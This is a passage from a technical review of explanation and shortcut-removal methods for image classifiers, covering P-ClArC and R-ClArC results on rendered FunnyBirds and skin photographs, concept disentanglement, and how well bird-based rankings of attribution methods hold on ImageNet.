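PCBM trains a simpler, concept-based model to imitate the network and takes the attributions from that model's weights. Neither TCAV nor any of the three versions of PCBM gave a positive correlation on both datasets. Each correlation was calculated from only 11 networks, and *Hide and Seek* is inconsistent about whether the second quantity being correlated is the accuracy gap or the accuracy on clean images.

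The result doesn't identify the shortcut. Falling attributions show that the listed concepts matter less, but the network could be relying on a colored block, a hospital tag or a legitimate feature missing from the list. The researchers saw the decline only because they had trained a series of networks with more and more blocks. Someone with a single finished network would have one average and nothing to compare it with.

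## Testing methods that remove a shortcut

Once researchers have found a shortcut, they need to stop the network from using it. They can test a repair by planting a shortcut and checking whether the repair raises accuracy on images where the artifact misleads the network, without changing accuracy on clean images. Retraining on cleaned data can achieve both, but cleaning the data takes manual work and retraining a large model takes a lot of computing. Several groups have therefore tried to edit the trained network.

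### A direction for each concept

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per number. A concept activation vector is the direction in which the point moves when the image gains a concept, such as stripes or a green box. The original method, from 2018, trains a linear classifier to distinguish the activations of images with the concept from those of images without it, and uses the classifier's weights as the vector.

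Suppressor variables can make these weights point the wrong way. As in the earlier two-feature example, suppose one activation is a₁ = q + noise, where q is 1 if the artifact is present and 0 otherwise, and another, a₂, is the same noise alone. The best classifier computes a₁ − a₂, which gives the vector (1, −1), although adding the artifact changes only a₁. Pahde and colleagues proposed a pattern-based vector that avoids this. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give its component for activation j as

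v_j = cov(a_j, q) / var(q)

Here the result is (1, 0), the direction in which the artifact really moves the activations. The classifier's vector is 45 degrees off.

### Projecting the artifact away

P-ClArC, short for Projective Class Artifact Compensation, uses the vector to erase the artifact inside the network. Write a for an image's activations, v for the artifact's vector scaled to length 1, and z for the average activations of images without the artifact. The method replaces a with

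h(a) = a − v × [v · (a − z)]

The dot product in the brackets measures how far the image lies from the clean average along v. Subtracting that amount gives every image the same value in that direction. The remaining layers then process the result, and none of the model's weights change.

A network with two activations shows how removing a shortcut can succeed or fail. The first is higher when the image contains a green box, and the second is higher when the bird has a beak that identifies class 1. The network predicts class 1 if their sum is above 5 and class 0 otherwise. Class 0 birds without the box have average activations of z = (1, 1).

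| Bird | Activations | Sum | Sum after projection, v = (1, 0) | Sum after projection, v = (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 with a box | (5, 1) | 6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Class 1, clean | (1, 6) | 7 | 7 | 2.8 |

Before the correction, the network misclassifies the first bird as class 1 because of the box. Using the vector (1, 0) fixes this and leaves the clean bird's activations unchanged. Using (0.8, 0.6) also fixes the first bird. But the clean bird lies 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3 units along that vector, so its activations become (1, 6) − 3 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−1.4, 4.2), and the network now classifies it as class 0.

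The direction can be tilted even when the estimate is good. If the network partly represents the box with the same activation that responds to the beak, (0.8, 0.6) may be the box's true direction, and removing the box will still remove evidence about the bird. P-ClArC can remove an artifact without losing other useful information only if the artifact's direction is at right angles to everything else the network needs.

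For several artifacts, the method puts their vectors side by side in a matrix V and removes every direction they span:

h(a) = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z)

Each additional artifact can take away one more dimension, and with it whatever else the network stored there.

### Correcting only some images

To limit this damage, Bareeva and colleagues proposed R-ClArC ("reactive" ClArC), which first runs the network normally and then applies the projection only if a condition holds. They tested two conditions and their combination. The class condition holds if the network predicts a class associated with the artifact. The artifact condition holds if a separate linear classifier detects the artifact in the activations.

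In the example above, the network initially assigns both birds to class 1, so the class condition would apply the correction to both and still ruin the result for the clean one. The artifact condition would apply it only to the bird with the box. This requires a good detector, and the detectors in these experiments were right on 89% to 100% of held-out examples.

Suppressing a cue only under certain conditions also helps when the cue is a shortcut for one class and real evidence for another. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a horse classifier that has learned to rely on the striped poles of show-jumping hurdles. Suppressing stripes everywhere would make zebras harder to recognize.

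### Results on birds and skin photographs

The experiments used three datasets. Two were the planted FunnyBirds sets described earlier. In the backdoor set, a green box switches the label from class 0 to class 1, and in the ten-artifact set, the artifacts appear only beside birds of class 0. The third dataset, ISIC2019, has 25,331 skin images in eight classes. Band-aids, skin markings and light reflections, none of them added deliberately, appear more often with certain benign lesions.

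The first table gives the percentage of clean images each network classified correctly.

| Images and network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | R-ClArC, class | R-ClArC, artifact | R-ClArC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor birds, ResNet18 | 98.8 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| Backdoor birds, VGG16 | 98.8 | 59.9 | 98.8 | 95.2 | 98.8 |
| Backdoor birds, EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 | 91.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
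| Ten-artifact birds, ResNet18 | 93.3 | 3.6 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| Ten-artifact birds, VGG16 | 91.8 | 4.6 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 91.8 |
| Ten-artifact birds, EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6 | 10.7 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 83.4 |
| Skin, ResNet18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| Skin, EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |

P-ClArC lowered clean accuracy in all nine cases, and R-ClArC with both conditions restored all or nearly all of the lost accuracy. Bareeva and colleagues conclude that R-ClArC does much less collateral damage, which is clearly true on clean images.

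The second table gives the accuracy on images that contain the artifact. For the skin images, it gives separate results for photographs with natural artifacts and for a "poisoned" test set, in which the researchers pasted a reflection onto every photograph.

| Images and network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | R-ClArC, class | R-ClArC, artifact | R-ClArC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor birds, ResNet18 | 12.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
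| Backdoor birds, VGG16 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 27.3 | 3.0 | 27.3 |
| Backdoor birds, EfficientNet-B0 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Ten-artifact birds, ResNet18 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Ten-artifact birds, VGG16 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| Ten-artifact birds, EfficientNet-B0 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skin, natural artifacts, ResNet18 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 80.4 |
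| Skin, natural artifacts, VGG16 | 78.6 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 82.1 | 83.9 |
| Skin, natural artifacts, EfficientNet-B0 | 83.9 | 60.7 | 58.9 | 60.7 | 58.9 |
| Skin, pasted reflection, ResNet18 | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 46.2 | 50.3 |
| Skin, pasted reflection, VGG16 | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| Skin, pasted reflection, EfficientNet-B0 | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 63.0 |

These results are much worse, with only one of the three networks recovering from the backdoor. VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 still responded to the green box after every version of the correction, and some versions made them respond to it more often. On the ten-artifact set, the corrected EfficientNet-B0 misclassified nearly every bird of class 0 that had an artifact beside it.

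### Why the clean accuracy comes back

The P-ClArC projection evidently left ResNet18 answering "class 0" for every bird and VGG16 answering "class 1". The backdoor test set has 100 birds of each class, and about 33 of the class 0 birds have the box, which leaves 67 clean birds of class 0 and 100 of class 1. A network that always answered "class 0" would be right on 67 of these 167 clean birds, or 40.1%, which is exactly ResNet18's result. One that always answered "class 1" would be right on 59.9%, which is exactly VGG16's. The published F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, match as well.

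ResNet18's 3.6% accuracy on the ten-artifact set is also consistent with always answering "class 0". Under the class condition, R-ClArC corrects only the images that the network already assigns to class 0. If the correction turns every answer into "class 0", it can't change those answers. In that case, accuracy returns to exactly 93.3% because the corrected network gives the same answers as the uncorrected one and still uses the shortcut. The combined condition produced the same accuracies. VGG16 shows the same pattern on the backdoor set, where the projection always produces "class 1" and the class condition applies it only to birds already assigned to class 1.

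ResNet18's success on the backdoor also looks less impressive. With the artifact condition, the method detects the box and then applies a projection that makes the network answer "class 0". Every test bird with a box belongs to class 0, so the network gets nearly all of them right. The test set has no birds from other classes with a box, so it can't show whether the network can now classify a bird correctly despite the box.

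Bareeva and colleagues also measured how much attribution from LRP, the backward-pass explanation method, fell on the artifact. For VGG16 on the backdoor set, R-ClArC with both conditions halved that share, from 22.7% to 11.3%, but accuracy on birds with the box stayed at 27.3%. A developer who judged the repair by its heat maps would have wrongly concluded that it was working.

### What the two datasets have in common

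ResNet18's accuracy on clean images fell from 93.3% to 3.6% on the birds and from 83.3% to 61.0% on the skin images, then returned to 93.3% and 83.0% with both conditions. The pattern on rendered images therefore also appears on photographs. But much of this agreement comes from the design of R-ClArC, which leaves most clean images uncorrected. Almost any harmful correction would do less damage to accuracy on clean images if a good detector prevented it from being applied to them.

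The experiment's design did not guarantee the outcome on images with the artifact, and those results differed between the datasets. With both conditions, ResNet18 rose from 12.1% to 97.0% on birds with the box but only from 50.1% to 50.3% on photographs with a pasted reflection. VGG16 gained nothing on the birds but rose from 20.1% to 27.4% on the photographs, where plain P-ClArC reached 56.8%. The bird results would have been a poor guide to choosing a network and correction method for the skin images.

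The experiments can't show whether rendering caused the difference, because the bird and skin tests also differed in other ways. The bird networks started from random weights, while the skin networks started from weights learned on ImageNet. The backdoor came with false labels, while the skin artifacts are only correlated with the diagnosis. There are also few photographs with natural artifacts. Their percentages are consistent with a set of 56 images, so each image would count for 1.8 percentage points. The reflections in the larger test come from real photographs, but they were also added to the images artificially.

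### How well the vectors match

Rendered scenes let researchers check a concept activation vector directly. Bareeva and colleagues rendered 1,000 matching pairs of birds, one without the green box and one with it, and recorded how the activations changed. They computed the average cosine similarity between these changes and the vector, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. For the skin images, they made pairs by cutting artifacts out of real photographs and blending them into clean ones. The table gives the scores of pattern-based vectors computed from such pairs.

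| Network | Green box (birds) | Reflection (skin) | Band-aid (skin) | Skin marking (skin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.824 | 0.617 | 0.406 | 0.406 |
| VGG16 | 0.779 | 0.919 | 0.588 | 0.608 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.859 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.440 |

ResNet18's vectors are about 35 degrees from the typical change on the birds and 52 degrees from it for reflections on skin. VGG16's angle is larger on the birds than for reflections, so these results don't show that vectors fit rendered images better. The artifact also matters at least as much as the dataset, since band-aids and skin markings score far below reflections in every network.

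With paired images, pattern-based vectors beat the weights of a linear classifier for all four artifacts and all three networks, so the finding carries over from birds to skin. On the green box, the classifier's weights scored only 0.04 to 0.13. The finding holds less well when the vectors come from ordinary dataset images, which are all that most users have. For EfficientNet-B0, the pattern-based vector then scored 0.854 on the green box but −0.077 on band-aids, and it did worse than the classifier's weights on all three skin artifacts. Tests on the birds alone would have missed this problem and made pattern-based vectors look safe to recommend.

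A well-matched vector doesn't guarantee a successful repair either. EfficientNet-B0 had the best match on the green box, but the repair didn't remove its backdoor. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing one direction may not be enough to remove an artifact's influence. They also show that the artifact directions overlap with useful ones. In ResNet18, clean birds of class 1 already lie far along the green-box vector, much like the clean bird in the two-activation example. In the skin images, the reflection vector is also activated by pale skin and white patches, which could matter for the diagnosis.

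### Pulling overlapping concepts apart

Concepts that often occur together tend to get similar vectors. In the CelebA portraits, for example, neckties and mustaches both appear mostly on men, so a vector for "necktie" also points partly toward "mustache". Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, try to separate such vectors without changing the network. They train all the vectors together and add a penalty for overlap:

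L = L_CAV + α × ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The first term keeps each vector close to its concept. Each row of C is a vector of length 1, so CCᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair, and it would equal the identity matrix I if all the vectors were at right angles. Two vectors with a similarity of 0.6 add 2 × 0.6² = 0.72 to the penalty, because the pair appears twice in the matrix. α sets how much separation matters. If it is too large, the vectors are well separated but no longer represent their concepts.

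The researchers used FunnyBirds to create an overlap of known strength, generating birds in which each beak type came with one particular tail type 70% of the time and with the other two tail types the remaining 30%. The training made the vectors almost orthogonal, and the vectors still separated images with a concept from images without it nearly as well as before.

This shows that the vectors can move apart, but separating images is a weak test of a vector's direction, because the classifier's weights failed on the green box. Rendering the same bird with two different beaks would show which way the activations move. Erogullari and colleagues could have made such pairs with the FunnyBirds generator, but did not. They also did not use the birds to test removing a shortcut.

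They tested removal on the CelebA portraits, using models trained to recognize blond hair. They added a timestamp to 40% of the blond portraits and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half of the portraits with a timestamp and 10% of the rest, so its vector overlapped with the timestamp's. P-ClArC with the ordinary timestamp vector helped slightly on portraits with a timestamp but sharply lowered accuracy on clean ones. With the separated vector, VGG16 did well on both.

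That is a better outcome than P-ClArC had on the birds, and it came without any condition. But the method had the unusual advantage of CelebA's labels for 40 attributes. The researchers separated the timestamp from all of them, including blond hair, which the network had to recognize. A hospital would need similar labels for whatever evidence it wanted to protect.

### Letting the network adapt

P-ClArC may do so much damage partly because the later layers never learned to work with projected activations. Delzer and Bender trained those layers further after the projection, for up to 100 passes through the data. They compared the method with four others, mostly on datasets where the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of the 800 training images, so only 8 images in each class contradicted it.

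In Squares, their simplest task, the network has to tell whether a small red square is dark or bright, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. In the CelebA task, it has to recognize smiles, and the shortcut is the opacity of a watermark. Camelyon17 consists of tissue samples from two hospitals whose images differ in color. The last dataset, microscope images of ovarian follicles, has a natural shortcut. A follicle's maturity depends on its layers of cells but also correlates with its size.

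The score averages the accuracy over four groups: each class with and without the shortcut cue. A network that used only the cue would get about 50%.

| Method | Squares | Smiles | Camelyon17 | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 51.1 | 51.3 | 55.3 | 72.5 |
| DFR: retrain the last layer on balanced data | 52.1 | 57.5 | 63.2 | 82.7 |
| Group DRO: give more weight to groups with high error | 61.3 | 56.3 | 72.6 | 79.2 |
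| P-ClArC with further training | 78.6 | 65.9 | 72.1 | 76.6 |
| RR-ClArC: penalize sensitivity along the vector | 79.6 | 68.7 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| CFKD: add corrected counterfactual images | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

With further training, P-ClArC improved the average in all nine settings of the study. It gained 27.5 points on Squares, where it ranked third, but only 4.1 on the follicles, where it ranked last. DFR ranked last on Squares and second on the follicles. The amount of data probably explains much of DFR's better rank on the follicles, because it had 372 balanced images there and only 32 for Squares. The uncorrected network also had less to gain on the follicles because its shortcut was weaker.

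The follicle results are less certain than the others. The rarest group had only 24 images for validation and testing combined, so a single test image can move the average by a point or more. CFKD did best on the natural shortcut as well as on Squares, but it needs a teacher to judge its generated images. In the experiments, the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which a real user with a biased dataset wouldn't have. Delzer and Bender intend a human expert to be the teacher.

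All the other methods need to know which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to identify these images automatically by grouping similar heat maps, but couldn't obtain usable groups in four of the nine settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have repeated the grouping where it did work.

### Correcting the explanation itself

Another method trains the network to give better explanations, in the hope that its behavior will also improve. A person marks the evidence that should count, and training penalizes the network when its heat map highlights something else. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) introduced a rendered dataset, CLEVR-Hans, to show where this method fails.

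The smaller version has three classes of scenes made from CLEVR's solids. Scenes in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is always gray in the training images. Scenes in the second contain a small sphere and a small metal cube, and the sphere is always metal in the training images. The third class has no misleading cue. In the test images, the color of the large cube and the material of the small sphere vary. A larger version has seven classes, four of which have a misleading cue.

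Stammer and colleagues compared an ordinary convolutional network with a two-stage model. The first stage lists each object's shape, size, color, material and position, and the second predicts the class from that list. The two-stage model's explanation can therefore show the influence of "gray" separately from that of "cube". The researchers simulated the human feedback, using masks of the relevant objects for the ordinary network and the true class rules for the two-stage model. The table gives accuracy on test images without the misleading correlation.

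| Model | Three classes, uncorrected | Three classes, corrected | Seven classes, uncorrected | Seven classes, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, corrected heat maps | 70.3 | 70.8 | 84.5 | 89.3 |
| Two-stage model, corrected property lists | 81.7 | 91.3 | 91.0 | 95.0 |

On three classes, correcting the heat maps moved them to the right objects but barely improved the network. A gray cube's color and shape occupy the same pixels, so a mask can't mark only one of them as irrelevant. On seven classes, however, correcting the heat maps gained 4.8 points, slightly more than correcting the property lists did, so feedback about location can evidently help with some rules.

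The comparison also favors the two-stage model. Its first stage had learned to recognize object properties from labeled CLEVR scenes, and the feedback it received effectively gave it the answers. A more realistic test gave the model a single instruction, never to rely on the color gray. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but the average over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, so accuracy on the other two must have fallen by about 13 points on average.

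*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) separated two ways of using the same feedback. Its images are photographs with small pictures of clothing pasted on, so they aren't 3D renders, but the exact outline of each object is known. The shortcut was a colored patch in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole image. It matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images.

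Two of their training objectives change the images the network sees:

- *Sufficiency* also trains the network on the object alone, with everything else replaced by an average color.
- *Uncertainty* covers the object and trains the network to give every class the same probability.

The other two objectives act on the heat map. *Invariance* penalizes any attribution outside the object, and *Alignment* rewards a map that resembles the object's outline.

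Changing the images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average when the shortcut no longer predicted the class, with the clearest gains from *Sufficiency*. Constraining the heat maps raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points, although it raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 points on average. These are best-case gains, because the researchers report each objective at the strength that worked best on test images with randomly assigned shortcuts.

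A further test explains the difference. Dembinsky and colleagues showed the networks either the object alone or the shortcut alone and compared the accuracies. After *Sufficiency* training, ResNet18 relied more on the object and less on the shortcut, most clearly for patches and for strongly correlated backgrounds. The effect was weaker for the tint, which also covers the object and so remains when the background is removed. The gray cube in CLEVR-Hans poses the same obstacle.

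Improving a network's accuracy and its reliance on the object didn't reliably make its explanations more faithful. With backgrounds that matched the class 95% of the time, *Sufficiency* improved both, yet faithfulness fell for all six explanation methods tested. One reason is that the uncorrected network's explanations could already be faithful, because they marked the shortcut it used. The faithfulness measure may also be partly responsible. It replaces pixels with an average color, and *Sufficiency* is the only objective that trains networks on objects surrounded by that color, so the altered images differ less from those networks' training data than from the other networks'.

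## Whether results on rendered birds hold on photographs

A ranking of explanation methods on rendered birds is useful to someone who works with photographs only if photographs would give a similar ranking. Hesse and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their findings "appear to translate well to real data". A year later they published a similar test for photographs, so readers can compare the two sets of results directly.

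### What the original claim rested on

The 2023 claim was based on agreement with earlier papers, not on a new experiment with photographs. Integrated Gradients did best among the gradient-based methods, as the literature suggested, and the B-cos network was easier to explain than a standard one, as its designers had reported. ProtoPNet's poor scores matched a study in which people found its similarities unconvincing, but that agreement is weaker than it seemed, because a coding error caused most of ProtoPNet's low correctness score. One finding contradicted the literature, which had favored absolute values over raw scores for Integrated Gradients.

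The evidence on realism is thinner. Hesse and colleagues tried realistic textures and backgrounds but reported only that the measurements were "largely unaffected" because the networks learned to ignore the additions. They gave no numbers, so readers can't tell whether any methods changed rank. The task also stayed the same, because every bird of a species still had identical parts. Real birds of one species differ in age, plumage and posture, and the trial didn't test that variation.

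The same paper acknowledges that the birds don't fully represent natural images and recommends testing new methods on both. *ConEx*, a recent example, reports results on FunnyBirds and deletion tests on photographs.

### Blanking one patch at a time

The test for photographs is the in-domain single-deletion score, or IDSDS. Hesse and colleagues divide each ImageNet picture into a grid of 4 × 4 patches, blank one patch at a time and record how far the logit of the correct class falls. They then add up the attribution map within each patch and compare the two rankings:

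IDSDS = (1/N) × Σ_n ρ(A_p(x_n), f(x_n) − f(x_n without patch p))

Here A_p(x_n) is the summed attribution in patch p, and ρ is the Spearman correlation over the 16 patches. The score is computed as in single deletion on the birds, except that it uses patches instead of body parts and isn't rescaled. Comparing the two therefore requires converting FunnyBirds correctness scores back to correlations.

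Ordinary ImageNet networks are not trained on images with blank squares, so Hesse and colleagues train each network for another 30 passes through the data, with one random patch blanked in half of the images. Intact images are then 16 times as common as images with any particular patch missing. The test uses the same ratio because it compares each intact image with its 16 blanked versions.

Choosing the patch at random also prevents the leak that affected ROAR, because a network can't infer the class from the position of the hole. Cutting out object parts along their outlines would bring the leak back, since the hole would have the shape of the part. Hesse and colleagues therefore rule out part-shaped deletions on photographs.

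The extra training seems to change the networks little. In ResNet-50 and VGG16, the only two networks compared this way, outputs and Grad-CAM maps changed far less than the two networks differ from each other. Randomly chosen channels in their last convolutional layer also responded to roughly the same pictures before and after. Accuracy on intact photographs rose the most for BagNet, which had by far the highest score, from 64.2% to 68.4%. It changed by at most 1.3 points for ResNet-50, VGG16, ViT-B/16 and the B-cos network.

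The score is stable. The ranking of methods was almost identical across five training runs of ResNet-50 with different random seeds, with rank correlations of at least 0.996. Filling the blanked patch with noise gave a correlation of 0.99 with the original ranking, and filling it with a blurred version of the image gave 0.96. Using 4 patches instead of 16 gave 0.93, and using 64 gave 0.90.

### Comparing the findings one by one

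The table gives correlations on both scales. All are for ResNet-50 except those for BagNet and the B-cos network, which are separate models. The baseline is the image that Integrated Gradients starts from, or that RISE uses to fill hidden regions. A zero baseline sets every pixel to zero, and a uniform baseline is random noise.

| Model or method | Birds | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.52 | 0.80 |
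| B-cos network | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| RISE, zero baseline | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| RISE, uniform baseline | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Input×Gradient, absolute values | 0.01 | 0.10 |

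BagNet and the B-cos network beat every method applied to ResNet-50 on both rendered birds and photographs. BagNet's lead is much larger on photographs, possibly because blanking a patch of a photograph always leaves the same flat color, while removing a part from a rendered bird uncovers new evidence.

Absolute values also lower the score of Integrated Gradients on photographs, a surprising result first seen on the birds. Hesse and colleagues traced the older, opposite finding to the design of the deletion tests, which compute a map once for the intact image and then keep deleting until almost nothing is left. When they recomputed the map after every deletion, the raw scores of Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient improved and became the best. In this case the rendered birds were a better guide than the earlier tests on real photographs. But the agreement between birds and photographs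 doesn't extend to Input×Gradient, which absolute values help on photographs and hurt on birds.

SmoothGrad lowers the scores of Integrated Gradients on both image sets. Networks without constant terms, such as X-DNN, score higher on both, but the gain on the birds is only about 0.02 and could be due to chance.

Among settings, the baseline for Integrated Gradients shows the clearest difference between birds and photographs. The zero baseline, which Hesse and colleagues call black, does better on the birds, and the uniform baseline does better on photographs. This is odd, because the test on photographs blanks patches with zeros, which ought to favor the zero baseline. The gap of 0.05 on the birds would be weak evidence by itself, since the score for Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 moved by 0.04 between two training runs. But Lei You found the same reversal in a separate comparison averaged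 over three networks. The zero baseline led by 0.271 to 0.200 on the birds, and the uniform one led by 0.295 to 0.242 on ImageNet. Someone who chose the baseline on FunnyBirds would probably choose the worse one for photographs.

The networks also come out in a different order. The next table shows Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, using You's figures for ImageNet.

| Images | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
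|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Photographs | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

VGG16 is easier to explain than ResNet-50 on both rendered birds and photographs, but the order of the transformer and ResNet-50 reverses. On the birds, four of the five methods with correctness scores on all three networks, including Integrated Gradients, scored higher on the transformer than on ResNet-50. Input×Gradient was the exception. On ImageNet photographs, Hesse and colleagues found lower scores on the transformer than on ResNet-50.

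Some findings on photographs have no counterpart on the rendered birds. On photographs, scores fell as networks became deeper, and more accurate networks tended to be harder to explain. Nearly all the networks tested on the birds had close to perfect accuracy, so they couldn't have revealed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

### How much agreement to expect

Hesse and colleagues published scores for 19 methods on ResNet-50 under both benchmarks, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.67. That correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how well two tests on photographs agree with each other, which can be calculated from the same paper's scores for two other ImageNet tests. One blanks single patches without the extra training. The other, incremental deletion, removes more and more of the image in order of importance. All the correlations below cover the same 19 methods.

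| Rankings compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| FunnyBirds and IDSDS | 0.67 |
| FunnyBirds and single patches, no extra training | 0.64 |
| FunnyBirds and incremental deletion | 0.38 |
| IDSDS and single patches, no extra training | 0.89 |
| IDSDS and incremental deletion | 0.37 |

The IDSDS ranking is closer to the ranking on rendered birds than to the incremental deletion ranking, although IDSDS and incremental deletion use the same photographs. For this set of methods, the scoring rule therefore affects the ranking more than the switch from rendered images to photographs does. Part of the 0.67 comes from the scoring rule that IDSDS shares with the rendered-bird benchmark, and that part is not evidence that results on the birds would predict the outcome of a different test.

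The rank correlation of 0.67 is also imprecise. Eleven of the 19 methods are variants of Integrated Gradients or Input×Gradient and five are variants of Grad-CAM, so there are far fewer than 19 independent comparisons. Fifteen of the bird correlations lie between 0.01 and 0.12, so a different training run could reorder many of them. Such noise usually lowers a rank correlation, so the underlying agreement may be somewhat higher.

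Rankings of attribution methods also differ among photographic datasets. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods on satellite images, food, scenes and ImageNet, using six network designs. Changing the dataset, the network or the order of deletion could produce very different rankings. The rankings stayed consistent only between checkpoints of the same training run. ROAD, which was meant to make deletion tests more consistent, did no better than simple alternatives across this wider range of settings. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) also found that scores vary strongly between image datasets, and it recommends evaluating methods separately for each use.

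*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) reports a more optimistic result. It compared 16 kinds of map on 15 combinations of dataset and network, and under its own metric the top three methods were largely the same on ImageNet, chest X-rays and a third dataset. SmoothGrad came first in almost all of those rankings, but IDSDS ranks SmoothGrad variants near the bottom on ImageNet. Stable rankings across datasets therefore don't show that a metric is right.

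Two sets of photographs may also disagree, so a disagreement between FunnyBirds and ImageNet isn't necessarily due to rendering. A fair test would measure whether FunnyBirds predicts ImageNet results worse than another photographic dataset does. None of these comparisons is such a test, because Duan and colleagues used different methods and a different scoring rule.

### DECAF on birds and on ImageNet

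Lei You also used DECAF to rank bird parts and ImageNet patches by importance. DECAF follows a network's response as two paired images gradually appear, in this case the original and a copy with one part or patch changed. The evidence component gives the importance score. The experiments on both datasets used the same three network designs.

The bird test fills a part in from the surrounding pixels or covers it with background texture, whereas the standard FunnyBirds protocol renders the bird again without the part. The test uses these edits only for scoring, and DECAF forms its pairs with a different edit. The test therefore measures whether an explanation can predict the effect of an edit that wasn't used to produce it.

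The next table shows the rank correlations for birds and ImageNet, averaged over the three networks. The last column has results for fewer methods on PartImageNet, a set of photographs with outlined object parts. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling.

| Method | Bird parts | ImageNet patches | PartImageNet parts |
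|---|---|---|---|
| DECAF, nine steps | 0.406 | 0.379 | 0.363 |
| DECAF, three steps | 0.372 | 0.359 | 0.350 |
| RISE | 0.302 | 0.179 | 0.299 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.271 | 0.242 | 0.289 |
| Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline | 0.200 | 0.295 | – |
| DeepLIFT | 0.197 | 0.341 | – |
| Input×Gradient | 0.019 | 0.098 | – |
| SmoothGrad | −0.045 | −0.015 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.299 | 0.447 | 0.426 |
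| Size of the logit change alone | 0.324 | 0.371 | 0.364 |

DECAF beats every general-purpose method on both birds and ImageNet, so its lead carries over. The bird result is better evidence for the method, because DECAF had not already measured the edits used for scoring. On ImageNet, its final step measures the same patch deletions that define the reference answer. KernelSHAP is listed separately there because it queries those deletions too. If DECAF's final step had kept the direction of each change as well as its size, it would have matched the reference perfectly. The size alone scores 0.371, almost as much as DECAF with nine steps.

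The other methods rank quite differently on birds and on ImageNet. Across the nine general-purpose methods You tested, the two rankings correlate at only 0.15. Nine methods are too few for a reliable estimate, and most of the disagreement comes from RISE, which ranks first on the birds, and DeepLIFT, which ranks first on ImageNet. SmoothGrad and Input×Gradient rank last on both. Users could therefore have used a bird benchmark to rule out the worst methods for photographs, but not to find the best one.

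The order of the networks is even less stable. On the edited birds, DECAF with nine steps scored 0.475 on the transformer, 0.451 on ResNet-50 and 0.293 on VGG16, the reverse of the order on ImageNet (0.105, 0.387 and 0.644). With the original rendered removals, VGG16 scored higher than ResNet-50, as on ImageNet (0.901 against 0.616 on the birds). The finding that VGG16 is easier to explain may therefore depend on how the test removes a part, even when the birds stay the same.

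### An audit of 72 networks

A separate experiment tests whether DECAF's three components mean the same thing on photographs as they did on rendered scenes. On the rendered 3D Shapes images, evidence for the wall color had closely followed how much a network relied on the wall. The photograph experiment used ImageNet-9, a set with nine broad classes in which the same foreground object appears on different backgrounds. It covered 24 existing ImageNet networks and 48 trained for the purpose, one for each combination of six designs, four versions of the training images and two random seeds.

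You counted a network as relying on the background in a given picture if it recognized the object on a background typical of its class, but a random background changed the answer or lowered the correct class's probability by at least 0.20. Evidence distinguished these cases from the rest with an AUROC of 0.930, compared with 0.900 for the total response. The plain difference between the two finished images scored higher than both, at 0.960, as expected, because that difference largely defines the behavior. Evidence still tracks reliance on the background in photographs, but a simple before-and-after comparison is enough to detect it here.

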